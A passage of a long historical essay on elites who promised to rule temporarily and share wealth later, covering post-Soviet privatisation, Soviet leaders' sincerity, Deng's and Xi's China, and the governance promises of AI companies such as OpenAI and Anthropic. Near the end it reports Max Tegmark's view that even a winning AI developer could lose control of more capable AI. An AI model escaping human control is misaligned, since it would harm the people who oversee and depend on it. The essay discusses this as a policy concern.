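Few of the Central European managers owned much in 1993. About a quarter of the managers in Hungary had a stake in the firm they ran, but the firm was usually small and the stake usually no more than 10 per cent. Others took money out through private subcontractors. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that people had reasons to hide such wealth, and that some officials had already gone into business by 1988. Private ownership in Hungary had also grown considerably by 1996. Eyal and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate what officials gained, but the gap between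 these countries and Russia is large.

Eyal and colleagues think officials in Central Europe took less because more people were watching them. Former dissidents, technicians and politicians distrusted one another, and journalists and parliamentary committees followed the sales of state companies. The survey cannot prove this, since the countries differed in many other ways, but the difference in scrutiny would explain why officials took more in Russia, where rival elites and the press were weaker.

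Former communists also returned to power in Central Europe through elections. Their successor parties won in Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994, then lost power at the next elections. *The New Elites in the Baltic States* (Steen, 1997) reports that some members of the old elite stayed because the new Baltic states needed competent leaders and had few others, although Russians lost their places in important institutions.

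Many of the newly rich had never been officials. Boris Berezovsky was a mathematician, and Roman Abramovich, an orphan, started out making and selling toys. They still needed officials to give them export licences or access to auctions. In Poland and Hungary the number of self-employed people doubled within about five years, and in Hungary foreign companies bought many of the large firms. These routes to wealth depended much less on having held a communist post.

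### How much of the old elite remained under Putin

Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, succeeded Yeltsin at the end of 1999. In *Long Soviet shadows*, Snegovaya and Petrov (2022) found that about 60 per cent of his elite had nomenklatura origins, although the nomenklatura had made up only 1 to 3 per cent of the Soviet population. They counted anyone who had been rising through the nomenklatura when the Soviet Union collapsed or whose parents had belonged to it. According to The Insider's account of the research, they studied the top 100 people, chosen by official position and experts' judgements of their influence.

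Most of these ties were to its middle and lower ranks. A writer in The Moscow Times (2025) rejects the idea of a hereditary Soviet aristocracy because many of these people are the children of minor officials such as factory directors. The objection is a good one, since managers' children do better than average in most countries, and the 60 per cent figure therefore partly measures the advantages of an educated family. The figure still shows that the end of communist rule did little to open the top of Russian society to the children of ordinary workers.

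### What happened to incomes

In *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2017), the economists Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman estimated Russian inequality from 1905 to 2016. They combined national accounts, household surveys, and wealth and tax data because surveys alone miss much of the income at the top. The richest tenth received less than 25 per cent of national income in 1990 and more than 45 per cent by 1996. The poorest half's share fell from about 30 per cent to less than 10 per cent, then recovered to about 18 per cent by 2015.

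Average income per adult in Russia rose by about 40 per cent between 1989 and 2016, according to Novokmet and colleagues. If the poorest half's share of income fell from 30 to 18 per cent over roughly that period, its average income fell by about a sixth. This overstates the loss somewhat, because shortages made Soviet incomes worth less than they looked and the figures leave out officials' privileges. But the 1990s were very hard for many people, and men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994.

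Inequality rose much more in Russia than in the former communist countries of eastern Europe or in China. Novokmet and colleagues link this to how Russia privatised its economy. They estimate that rich Russians hold about as much wealth abroad as all Russian households hold in financial assets at home. A small number of people had become rich from property that had officially belonged to the whole people, and Russian tax collectors could not reach much of their money.

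### How well Trotsky's forecast did

In 1936 Trotsky predicted that Soviet officials would try to become shareholders so that they could leave their privileges to their children. His forecast fits Russian factory directors well, as it does Viktor Chernomyrdin, who turned the Soviet gas ministry into the company Gazprom in 1989 and ran it before becoming prime minister. But Trotsky did not foresee how many party officials would miss the chance to become shareholders, or how much state property would go to outsiders such as Berezovsky. In Central Europe, his forecast fits managers better than it fits the party secretaries he had grouped with them.

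His theory also explains why so few officials fought to save the system. A district party secretary who lost his post had little to leave his children, but a director who had bought shares in his factory could expect to do better after communism. The prospect of ownership gave many officials a reason to accept the end of communist rule when it came, but it probably did not cause that end, since most of the taking of state property began after Gorbachev's reforms had made it possible.

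Russia's new owners did not get the security Trotsky thought they wanted. The police arrested Khodorkovsky in 2003 after he financed opposition parties, and a state company took over most of his oil company, Yukos. *The Kremlin's Loyal Praetorians* (2026), a study by the Polish state research centre OSW, describes a system in which only the most powerful can feel fairly safe in what they own. Putin has been placing his relatives and those of his confidants in important posts, which OSW sees partly as a way to keep income from corruption in the same families after his death. Rich Russians can now legally leave their companies to their children, but the children may need friends in the government to keep the companies.

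## Whether communist leaders believed their promises

Many of the factory directors who became shareholders in the 1990s had spent years making speeches about communism, which could suggest that neither they nor earlier leaders had ever meant it. If the promise of temporary power failed because leaders lied, choosing honest leaders would be a good protection, but if they were sincere, people need some other protection.

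Before the late 1980s, historians relied mainly on speeches, newspapers and memoirs to judge what Soviet leaders believed. Since then they have also been able to read minutes of closed meetings, private letters and diaries. Bukharin's widow, Anna Larina, received a letter from him 54 years after he wrote it in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Bukharin's Letter From the Grave*. Stalin's papers include drafts of speeches, letters to colleagues and logs of visitors to his office, though Tony Wood's *Lives of Jughashvili* notes that many police files and presidential papers remain closed.

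### The same words in private

J. Arch Getty and Oleg Naumov, who published many of the Soviet Communist Party's secret documents in *The Road to Terror* (1999), found that its leaders talked to one another in much the same terms as they used in public. Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin reached the same conclusion, and in *Stalin/Putin* (Open Society Foundations, 2015) he calls it the most important fact in the formerly secret documents. Leaders who didn't believe in Marxism might have dropped its vocabulary in private and talked about "kulaks", for instance, as convenient people to blame.

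In July 1932, when hungry peasants were taking grain from the collective farms, Stalin wrote privately to his deputies Lazar Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov that capitalism had beaten feudalism by making private property sacred, and that socialism had to do the same for public property. He gave them this theory of history when he could have said only that the state needed the grain. The decree that August against such thefts called public property "sacred and inviolable".

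Kotkin also points to what Stalin gave up and risked. He was an excellent student who gave up a promising future for some 17 years of poverty, prison and exile. In power, he forced through a collectivisation that endangered his dictatorship, though he could have chosen a safer policy if he had wanted only to stay in office. This is good evidence that Stalin was a Marxist, but it does not show that he expected to give up power. He had laughed in the margin at Engels's prediction that the state would wither away.

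Private talk was also dangerous. Of the 22 full members of the Politburo in the period covered by its surviving transcripts, only four besides Stalin died of natural causes, according to the Hoover Institution. Only 31 verbatim transcripts survive, and once Stalin had consolidated power, stenographers made them only when he wanted them, as Paul Gregory explains in *Lenin's Brain*. The historians Sarah Davies and James Harris write that his colleagues' letters to him were still friendly and informal in the early 1930s but became sycophantic within a decade. Sheila Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, warns that Stalin's personal archive is "so beautifully crafted as to be a work of art".

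The leaders also lied in private. *Attacks on Bukharin and Rykov*, a transcript published by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, records a party meeting where Stalin claimed that his opponents planned to open the country to English capital and had asked the English not to make them admit it. The similarity between the leaders' private and public language could therefore mean that they believed what they said or that they were performing in both settings. Letters from the 1920s and early 1930s are better evidence because colleagues could still disagree with Stalin then.

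Yuri Slezkine's *The House of Government* (2017) follows the families who lived in a huge block of flats for officials across the river from the Kremlin. It also draws on material from before the revolution, when declaring oneself a Bolshevik could lead to prison and brought no privileges. Slezkine compares the early Bolsheviks to a religious sect whose members expect the old world to end in their lifetimes. Many of them became ill or despondent in the 1920s, when private shops reopened and the promised age had not come. The first five-year plan gave them hope again. The comparison explains their impatience well, but it explains less about what they did in office, because sects seldom have armies or control grain exports.

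### What Bukharin wrote to different readers

Bukharin, who had opposed collectivisation, saw crowds of starving women and children at the stations while travelling through Ukraine by train. According to Marxistarkiv's *Mordet på Bucharin*, back in Moscow he asked how anyone could live if this was happening ten years after the revolution, and collapsed sobbing on a sofa. At the party conference of 1932 he spoke only about technical questions in industry.

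The police arrested Bukharin in February 1937. On 10 December he wrote to Stalin from prison, in a letter that Nicolas Werth translated into French as *Boukharine à Staline* (1937). He gave his word of honour that he was innocent of the crimes he had confessed to, but promised not to withdraw the confessions in public. Then he tried to explain why he had to be destroyed anyway. He supposed that the leadership had a "great and bold idea" of a general purge, because war threatened and the country was moving towards democracy. The purge would remove the guilty, the doubtful and those who might become doubtful, so it could not leave him out. He thought it petty to compare his own fate with plans of such importance to the world. The thought that Stalin might actually believe he was guilty tormented him most.

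Bukharin's letter to Stalin does not read like the work of a man who thought communism was a fraud, but he was also begging, so he had every reason to tell Stalin that the purge was a great idea. He asked to see his wife before the trial and to be given morphine instead of a bullet. If Stalin spared him, he offered to go to America and campaign against Trotsky, leaving his wife as a hostage for six months, or to spend 25 years in a labour camp and set up a university and museums there.

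Shortly before his arrest, Bukharin had given his wife another letter, addressed to future leaders of the party. Marxistarkiv's *Bucharins sista brev och tal* recounts that she memorised it. In it he described the political police as a hellish machine that could turn any party member into a traitor. He still expected those future leaders to march victoriously to communism, and told them that their banner would carry a drop of his blood. Because he praised the purge to Stalin and condemned it to people who might one day clear his name, neither letter is a safe guide to what he thought of it, but both express faith in communism.

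*Bukharin and his Trial*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, records that Bukharin called Stalin "the hope of the world" in court in March 1938. In *Bukharin's appeals for clemency, March 13 1938*, written two days before the police shot him, he wrote of his "more and more frightful crimes" and said that he had "disarmed" himself from within. The previous December, he had told Stalin that he had to confirm the charges because otherwise people might think he was not laying down his arms. He used the party's language as fluently for a confession he had privately called false as for things he believed.

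### Pay, food and self-interest

In February 1932 the Politburo abolished a cap on party members' pay that had survived from Lenin's time, and did not publish the decision. The historian Elena Osokina describes in *Our Daily Bread* how senior officials and their families could still buy meat and butter cheaply from shops closed to the public during the famine that followed.

An official could eat this food and still believe the party's promises. He might think that the country needed him to be healthy, or that there would soon be enough for everyone. But Stalin publicly defended higher pay for skilled workers in 1931, and the leaders could have defended higher pay for party officials just as openly if they thought workers would accept it.

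Greed poorly explains the conduct of the men closest to Stalin. Molotov lost his posts after opposing Khrushchev in 1957. He still defended Stalin in old age, even though Stalin had sent Molotov's wife to prison camp and exile. The writer Felix Chuev, who visited him from 1969, found a thrifty man who wore the same hat and coat for years. In *Molotov Remembers*, he tells Chuev that he writes about socialism and why people need it, not memoirs. He could hardly have expected a reward for this. But he had a reason to keep believing in socialism, because if he stopped, he would have to accept that he had helped kill a great many people for nothing.

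Self-interest can also change what a person sincerely believes. The historian Jochen Hellbeck studied the diary of Stepan Podlubny, a young man in Moscow who hid that his father had been deported as a kulak. Podlubny worried that his own thoughts might be wrong and tried to train himself to think like a good Soviet citizen. He wanted to believe because he needed to be accepted. An official whose flat and car depended on the party's rule would likewise have found it comfortable to believe that the country could not do without the party.

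### Which beliefs weakened first

A leader can believe in a classless society without expecting it soon, or without thinking that his own party must rule until it arrives. The Soviet leaders seem to have lost confidence in its timetable first and in their own right to rule last.

**Lenin's generation** expected communism to arrive quickly. In October 1920 Lenin told the Communist youth league that fifteen-year-olds would live in a communist society in ten or twenty years. A year later he admitted in print that the government had been wrong to think it could go straight to communist production and distribution in a country of small peasants. He kept the goal, and he did not conclude that the party's mistake was a reason to let voters choose another party.

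Stalin's generation also gave up part of the goal when he announced in 1939 that the state might have to remain even under communism. His officials still drafted plans for free bread, so they had not given up on abundance.

Khrushchev revived the timetable, which shows that belief did not steadily fade from one leader to the next. He warned the drafters of the 1961 Programme against promises the party could not keep, which he would have had little reason to do if he had regarded the Programme as a trick. Molotov wrote to the Central Committee to denounce the Programme as unrevolutionary. Both men believed in communism but had very different ideas about how to reach it.

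There is much less evidence that **Brezhnev's generation** believed in the goal. Brezhnev's niece, Luba Brezhneva, wrote in a memoir that he told her father communism was a tale for the public, who needed something to believe in after losing the church and the tsar. The remark is second-hand and she disliked the system, so it doesn't prove what he thought. But it fits the diary that Anatoly Chernyaev, a senior official in the Central Committee's international department, began in 1972. Chernyaev wrote about Brezhnev's failing health and love of medals, the shortages in the shops, and the tedium of producing official texts. Bill Keller, who reported from Moscow in the late 1980s, recalled in the Open Society Foundations conversation that most of the professed devout communists he met were completely cynical.

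Soviet officials did not offer to give up power. An article of the 1977 constitution described the party as the leading force in society, and Gorbachev, who did believe in a reformed socialism, defended that article until early 1990.

The order makes sense given how hard each belief was to keep. A date for communism can pass without communism arriving, which is embarrassing. A distant goal is easy to keep, but it is also easy to stop thinking about. The belief that the party must rule justified the leaders' own jobs, and they could treat every failure as proof that the country needed firmer leadership.

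### When public words stop being evidence

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people misstate what they want because of how others might react. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that this can make a hated government look popular until just before it falls.

In a hypothetical group of ten people who all dislike their government, one will protest alone, and the others will join only when enough people are already protesting. If the second person needs to see two protesters, he stays home, and so do the other eight. If a small grievance makes him willing to join just one, his joining may bring in a third, and the protest can spread to nearly all of them. In either case, nine of the ten would have sounded loyal the day before.

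Leaders who punish disagreement, like outside observers, have trouble telling whether people believe what they say. In *Extract from J.V. Stalin's presentation* (1936), Stalin reminds the Central Committee that Kamenev and Zinoviev had declared in 1932 that the party was right. "We believed them; we were mistaken," he said. Disagreeing with him had become so dangerous that loyal and disloyal members said the same things, and he then saw professions of loyalty as a possible disguise.

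The journalist John Rettie (2006) tells a story, which some people think is apocryphal, about Khrushchev's speech against Stalin in 1956. A delegate shouted to ask why Khrushchev and his colleagues had not got rid of Stalin. Khrushchev demanded to know who had said that, and when nobody answered, he told the delegates that now they understood why he and his colleagues had not.

Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who grew up in Leningrad, thinks that dividing people's words into private truths and public lies misses much of late Soviet life. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), he argues that after Stalin died nobody had the authority to correct official language, so the people who wrote it repeated approved phrases to be safe. One new youth-league secretary struggled with his first speech until his predecessor told him to use an old one as a model. People voted for resolutions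 without paying attention to their contents, though many of them did value equality and education. Raising a hand showed that they were normal members and left them free to get on with work or friendships they cared about.

The speaker Kuran describes hides his belief, while the one Yurchak describes may have no belief about the sentence he is reading out. A listener in 1975 could not tell from a speech about the communist future whether the speaker expected that future, because convinced and bored communists gave the same speech. Better evidence would be an official doing something a cynic would avoid, such as publishing a target he might miss or accepting a limit on his time in office.

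### What a sincere founder's word is worth

The early leaders probably believed in the society they promised. Their sincerity made them willing to suffer for it and helped them justify making other people suffer. But it gave nobody a way to hold them to the promise. A founder who expects to give up power once the danger has passed may sincerely believe, ten years later, that the danger remains.

A leader who intends to keep his promise may be replaced by someone who never made it. Suppose, for illustration, that each new leader has an 80 per cent chance of intending to keep the promise he inherits, and that one unwilling leader can end it. The chance that the promise survives four leaders is then about 41 per cent. The real chance may be lower, because a leader who prepares to share power threatens the careers of the officials he depends on. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and the party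 soon dropped his limits on officials' terms.

Lenin had trouble controlling even the first succession. In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, he warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and proposed removing him as general secretary. Party leaders read the notes to congress delegates in May 1924, four months after Lenin died, but Stalin kept his post.

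## China's promise that some would get rich first, 1978 to 2026

When Mao died in 1976, most Chinese people were very poor. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the party's most powerful leader. He kept communism as the ultimate goal but promised that some people would get rich long before that.

That December Deng (1978) proposed to a party conference that some regions, enterprises, workers and peasants should earn more than others, and sooner, if they worked harder and contributed more. He expected their neighbours to see the results and copy them. Meanwhile the state would give strong material support to the poorest regions, mainly in the northwest and southwest. In *Let the Facts Speak for Themselves* (1986), Deng said the advanced regions had an obligation to help the backward ones.

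In *Unity Depends On Ideals and Discipline* (1985), Deng also said that if the policy led to polarisation, "it would mean that we had failed", and that a new bourgeoisie would mean the party had strayed from the right path. He wanted to limit the wealth of those who got rich first, for example through income tax. They could also give money for schools and roads, but he wanted no quotas for these donations and little publicity. The party's newspaper put a long account of the speech on its front page, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Anyone in China could quote Deng's promise, unlike the draft promises that Stalin had kept secret.

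Deng never said how unequal the country would have to be before he would call it polarised. In 1984 he forecast that it would not polarise over the next 20 to 30 years. In *Bourgeois Liberalization Means Taking the Capitalist Road* (1985), he argued that a new bourgeoisie was impossible because wealth belonged first to the state and then to the people. His argument could hold only while the state or collectives owned most of the economy.

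On a tour of southern China, Deng (1992) said that rich areas would eventually pay more tax to help poor ones, but "not too soon". He thought the end of the century might be the right time to start. He also recalled a man in Anhui province who had made a million yuan early in the reforms selling "Fool's Sunflower Seeds". Many people had wanted the authorities to act against him, but Deng had refused because people would have thought the policy had changed.

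The party's promise to let some people get rich first was fairly credible because it needed their investment. If it had punished one successful trader, others would have stopped investing. The people who were supposed to benefit later had much less to withhold.

### A stage that would last a century

Deng ruled out challenges to party rule in 1979, before most of the reforms began. People in Beijing and other cities were putting up posters that demanded democracy and human rights. On 29 March the police arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had written one of the best-known posters, and a court later sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. On 30 March, in *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles* (1979), Deng told party theorists that nobody could question the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, or Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong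 Thought.

Deng rejected Mao's theory that a bourgeoisie existed inside the party. But he said that spies, criminals and embezzlers remained, and that fighting them was a special form of class struggle. As long as class struggle and imperialism existed, he thought it "inconceivable" that the army, police, courts and prisons should wither away. Since every country has embezzlers, this condition was even harder to meet than the one Stalin set in 1939.

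The party still had to explain why it was bringing back private business after thirty years of socialism. In October 1987 Zhao Ziyang, the acting general secretary, told a party congress that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", which Deng had explained that August as the underdeveloped part of socialism. The stage had begun in the mid-1950s and would last about a hundred years, by which time China should have become a moderately developed country. The party could have said that socialism had come too early, or that China needed a period of capitalism first, but Zhao later recalled that either answer could have started a theoretical dispute and perhaps killed the reforms.

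The theory justified anything that contributed to economic growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's New Economic Plan* (1987). Brezhnev had also added a stage before communism, but the Chinese party admitted more openly how poor its country was and set a rough date for reaching moderate prosperity. It did not offer to give up any power when that date arrived. In 1992 Deng said that consolidating socialism would take a dozen generations or even several dozen, which is at least 300 years if a generation lasts 25.

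### How much richer people became

The best-known figures on poverty come from *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), by the World Bank and a research centre of the Chinese government. The number of people in China living on less than $1.90 a day, at 2011 international prices, fell by close to 800 million in forty years, almost three-quarters of the worldwide reduction. The share of Chinese people below that line fell from about 88 per cent in 1981 to well under 1 per cent by 2018. The government uses its own rural line of 2,300 yuan a year at 2010 prices, and in February 2021 it announced that nobody remained below it.

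In 2023, Dylan Sullivan, Michail Moatsos and Jason Hickel disputed the starting poverty rate of 88 per cent. They argued that a poverty line set in dollars doesn't account for the cheap food and housing that people had before market reform. When they counted who could afford a basket of basic goods, extreme poverty averaged less than 6 per cent in the 1980s, rose steeply in the 1990s and then fell again. Their method probably understates poverty in the 1980s, because shortages meant that people could not always buy goods at official prices. But they have a point that the 88 per cent figure is doubtful for a country where most people received some grain and basic health care outside the market.

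The gains are still very large when measured by income instead of a poverty line. In *Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China, 1978–2015* (2019), Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimated that average income per adult rose about ninefold between 1978 and 2015. The poorest half's share of income fell from 27 to 15 per cent, so its average income rose about fivefold. Piketty and Zucman used much the same method for Russia, where the poorest half became poorer in the decades after 1989.

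The richest tenth's share of income, also 27 per cent in 1978, rose to 41 per cent by 2015. If the poorest half had kept its 1978 share of the same total, its income in 2015 would have been 80 per cent higher. The party can reply that the total would have been smaller, because people worked and invested to get ahead. That is probably true of the early reforms, but it is harder to believe that growth required all of the inequality that followed.

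Most of the increase in income inequality came before the mid-2000s. The World Inequality Lab's more recent estimates are that the top tenth receives a little over 40 per cent of income and the bottom half about 14 per cent, so the gap is no longer widening quickly but has not closed.

Deng was wrong that no new bourgeoisie would emerge. Piketty and his colleagues estimate that the public share of national wealth fell from about 70 per cent in 1978 to about 30 per cent in 2015. The party began to welcome private businessmen as members in 2001, and Forbes counted 516 billionaires in China, including Hong Kong, in 2025. Whether China also failed Deng's test on polarisation depends on the definition. In 1992 he described polarisation as the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer, which did not happen, although the rich and poor did move far apart. Only the party could officially decide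 which meaning counted.

### What people in the countryside are still waiting for

The government began helping the people and regions left behind roughly when Deng had suggested. In 2000 it started a large investment programme in the western provinces. It abolished the agricultural tax in 2006 and introduced a new rural pension in 2009.

By official figures, the average city dweller had 2.6 times the income of the average villager in 1978. The ratio fell to about 1.8 in the mid-1980s, when farming reforms raised peasants' incomes, then rose to 3.3 by 2009 and fell again to about 2.3 by 2025. On this measure China is only slightly more equal than when Deng made his first speech, though both groups are far richer. In official surveys for 2024, the poorest fifth of the population had an average income of about 9,500 yuan ($1,300) a year, less than a tenth of the richest fifth's.

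Household registration, or *hukou*, helps maintain the gap. Since 1958 it has tied people's access to schools, health insurance and other services to the place where they are registered. In 2023 about 66 per cent of the population lived in towns and cities, but only 48 per cent had urban registration. The difference is about 250 million people. Many of them work in construction and cleaning but cannot send their children to the local secondary school. Smaller cities have dropped most of their restrictions, while Beijing and Shanghai still choose newcomers by a points system that favours the educated.

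Rural pensions are very low. In 2025 the government raised the minimum to 143 yuan a month, about $20. The pension scheme pays about 180 million old people, most of them rural, and many receive somewhat more than the minimum because they contributed or live in richer provinces. Retired urban employees receive more than 3,000 yuan a month on average.

### Common prosperity under Xi Jinping

In August 2021 Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, told its economic commission that the time had come to promote common prosperity. He wanted gaps in income and consumption to begin narrowing by 2025, everyone to have equal access to basic public services by 2035, and common prosperity to be basically achieved by the middle of the century. He also warned against "welfarism" that would support idle people. The 2022 party congress added the gradual achievement of common prosperity to the party constitution,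 as China Daily's *Full text of resolution on Party Constitution amendment* (2022) records. Under the constitution, the party must still encourage some areas and people to become well-off first.

The government made the eastern province of Zhejiang a demonstration zone. The choice was likely to make the policy look good, because Zhejiang was already one of the richest and most equal provinces. Its urban incomes were 1.96 times its rural incomes in 2020. The plan was to bring that ratio below 1.9 by 2025, and it had fallen to 1.83 by 2024. The plan also called for an average income of 75,000 yuan by 2025, but the average in 2024 was only about 67,000.

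Technology companies came under heavy pressure at the same time. Regulators stopped the share offering of the payments company Ant in November 2020, and the following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Within weeks of Xi's speech, the internet company Tencent doubled its pledge for social projects to 100 billion yuan, and Alibaba promised the same amount by 2025. Some of Alibaba's money was for investment in technology and small firms rather than gifts. Deng had wanted donations without quotas or much publicity. These pledges had no formal quotas, but they were very public, and the companies had good reason to be frightened.

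Donations made under pressure may pay for good hospitals, but nobody can claim them as a right, and they can stop when the pressure does. The pressure eased once growth slowed. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and asked them to promote common prosperity after getting rich first.

Deng's preferred way to share wealth was income tax, but personal income tax raised only about 1 per cent of GDP in 2024. China has no inheritance tax. Shanghai and Chongqing have taxed some homes since 2011, and in October 2021 the legislature authorised a wider five-year trial of property tax. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that many officials and party members opposed the tax, and that the leadership had cut the planned trial from about 30 cities to about ten. In March 2022 the finance ministry said conditions were not right to extend the trial that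 year. House prices were falling by then, which was a good reason to wait, but the government had also failed to introduce a national property tax during the long boom before.

In March 2026 the legislature approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The party's proposals for the plan promised to raise the basic pension gradually and improve services for migrants. They also called for household incomes to grow in step with the economy. If every household's income grew at that rate, the gap between rich and poor would stay the same in percentage terms but widen in yuan. In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund urged China to spend more on social protection, especially in the countryside, and to reform household registration faster. It argued mainly that families would save less and buy more if they feared old age and illness less.

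### The power that was never part of the bargain

China has kept part of the promise to share wealth, and hundreds of millions of people are better off for it. But the party has not let anyone outside it compete for national power. Hillman and Ji (2025) write in *The Communist Party of China* that it has "maintained its monopoly of political power" while repeatedly reinventing itself. The Centre for Independent Studies (2021), an Australian think tank, points out that the party, unlike the Kuomintang, has never asked the Chinese people for their support through an election.

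Deng thought old leaders should step aside for younger ones, and he tried to make turnover regular. The 1982 state constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms. In February 2018 the party's Central Committee proposed removing the limit (The Washington Times, 2018), and the legislature agreed the next month by 2,958 votes to two. Xi began a third term as president in 2023. The presidency matters less than the party leadership, which had no term limit in its rules, but the change ended the expectation that leaders would leave after ten years.

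The government calls its system "whole-process people's democracy". *Organisation and (Lack of) Democracy in the Chinese Communist Party* (2023) describes the party as top-down and secretive by design, following democratic centralism, a principle it took from Lenin. Voters elect village committees and the lowest people's congresses, but the party controls who can stand, and voters have no say over who governs the country.

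The promise to end coercion has largely disappeared. In the constitution it adopted in October 2022, the Communist Party of China (2023) still calls communism its "highest ideal and ultimate goal", but it says the primary stage will last more than a century and does not mention the withering away of the state. The Chinese scholar Yu argues in *The Formation and Essential Content of Lenin's Thought on the Long-term Leadership* that the party, like Lenin's state, will wither away only in the higher stage of communism. In practice, coercion has grown. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial, perhaps a million by some outside estimates, in what the government called vocational training centres.

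### Who can claim the promised share

The party argues that it has to stay in power in order to share wealth. Deng asked in 1979 who else could organise the economy and the country's modernisation, and in 1987 he said that without the party there would be chaos and no development. Its leaders can point to the campaign against rural poverty between 2013 and 2020. The party sent more than three million officials to work in poor villages and spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan. It also made rich eastern provinces pay for projects in the west, which might well have been harder for a government that depended on voters in rich places such as Shanghai.

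This is a serious argument, but the party had the same monopoly during the famine of 1959 to 1961, so that alone cannot explain the later success. Taiwan introduced national health insurance in 1995, when its ruling party was facing real elections, which suggests that competition can also push a government to share. The property tax also weakens the party's case, because if unchallenged rule makes redistribution possible, a party with no opposition should have been able to tax its own officials' flats.

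Critics answer that the people still waiting to share in the wealth have no reliable way to make the party keep its promise. Workers may join only the official trade union federation. In 2018 workers at Jasic, a welding equipment factory in Shenzhen, tried to set up their own branch of it. Students from Marxist societies at leading universities, who took the party's teaching about the working class seriously, came to support them. The police detained the workers and dozens of their supporters.

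Chinese people have some leverage. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against the strict pandemic lockdowns, and the government dropped most of the rules within two weeks, though the virus was already escaping its control. Pensioners scattered across villages find it much harder to pressure the government. Many of them spent decades delivering grain to the state at low prices. Another 100 yuan a month for all 180 million people in their pension scheme would cost about 216 billion yuan a year, roughly 0.15 per cent of China's GDP in 2025. Some delegates to the national legislature have asked for increases of that size, but the government raised the minimum by 20 yuan in 2025, and the pensioners could not vote for anyone who offered more.

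## Promises to control artificial intelligence first and share its benefits later, 2015 to 2026

The leaders of several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also expect a few organisations to become extremely powerful before everyone benefits. Their promises resemble those of the earlier movements in that a small group that understands what is coming has to lead now, and other people will get their share later. But none of these leaders claims dictatorial power. They run businesses under existing laws, and some have asked governments to regulate them.

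### OpenAI's promises and its changing structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, wanted AI to benefit humanity and thought they could pursue this better if they did not have to make money. A few weeks later Sutskever wrote to the others that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He added that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk agreed.

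In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed raising money through a company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew. Sutskever, writing also for Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship by whoever controlled advanced AI, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. This objection applied even if Musk was sincere, because he would still have decided whether to give up control. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

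In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is a fairly specific end condition, but OpenAI would estimate the chance itself and decide whether its rival was careful enough. The charter gave no date or amount for sharing the benefits.

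In 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, set up a company under its control to attract investors. Their returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. The caps applied automatically, which made them a better promise than a general wish to benefit humanity.

The non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees had more leverage because the company could not run without them.

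OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to end the non-profit's control. It reversed this part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure that took effect in October 2025, the non-profit still appoints the company's board, but profits are no longer capped. In place of the cap, the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares, and the right to more if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but made less sense with many competitors.

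The change matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors' caps add up to $1 trillion. If the company is worth exactly that, the non-profit gets nothing under the cap and $260 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If the company is worth $10 trillion, the non-profit gets $9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion from the stake, leaving aside the extra shares. The non-profit does better under the cap once the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI therefore gave the non-profit more in ordinary cases, but gave up some of the sharing it had promised if the company became extraordinarily valuable, which was the case the cap was meant for.

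### Democracies first

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, one of its main competitors, in 2021. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by denying rivals the chips they need. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries were better off joining.

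Amodei calls this strategy the "entente", as does the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, according to the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark opposes it because he thinks nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so even the winner of the race would lose control. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic stressed that democracies needed to keep the lead in AI.

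The coalition would share the benefits gradually instead of waiting for a final victory, which makes the promise easier to check. But its lead would have to last until its adversaries gave up competing. Stalin's 1939 condition for the end of the state also depended on foreign governments. Unlike Soviet citizens, voters in a democracy could replace their leaders during the wait, as long as elections still worked.

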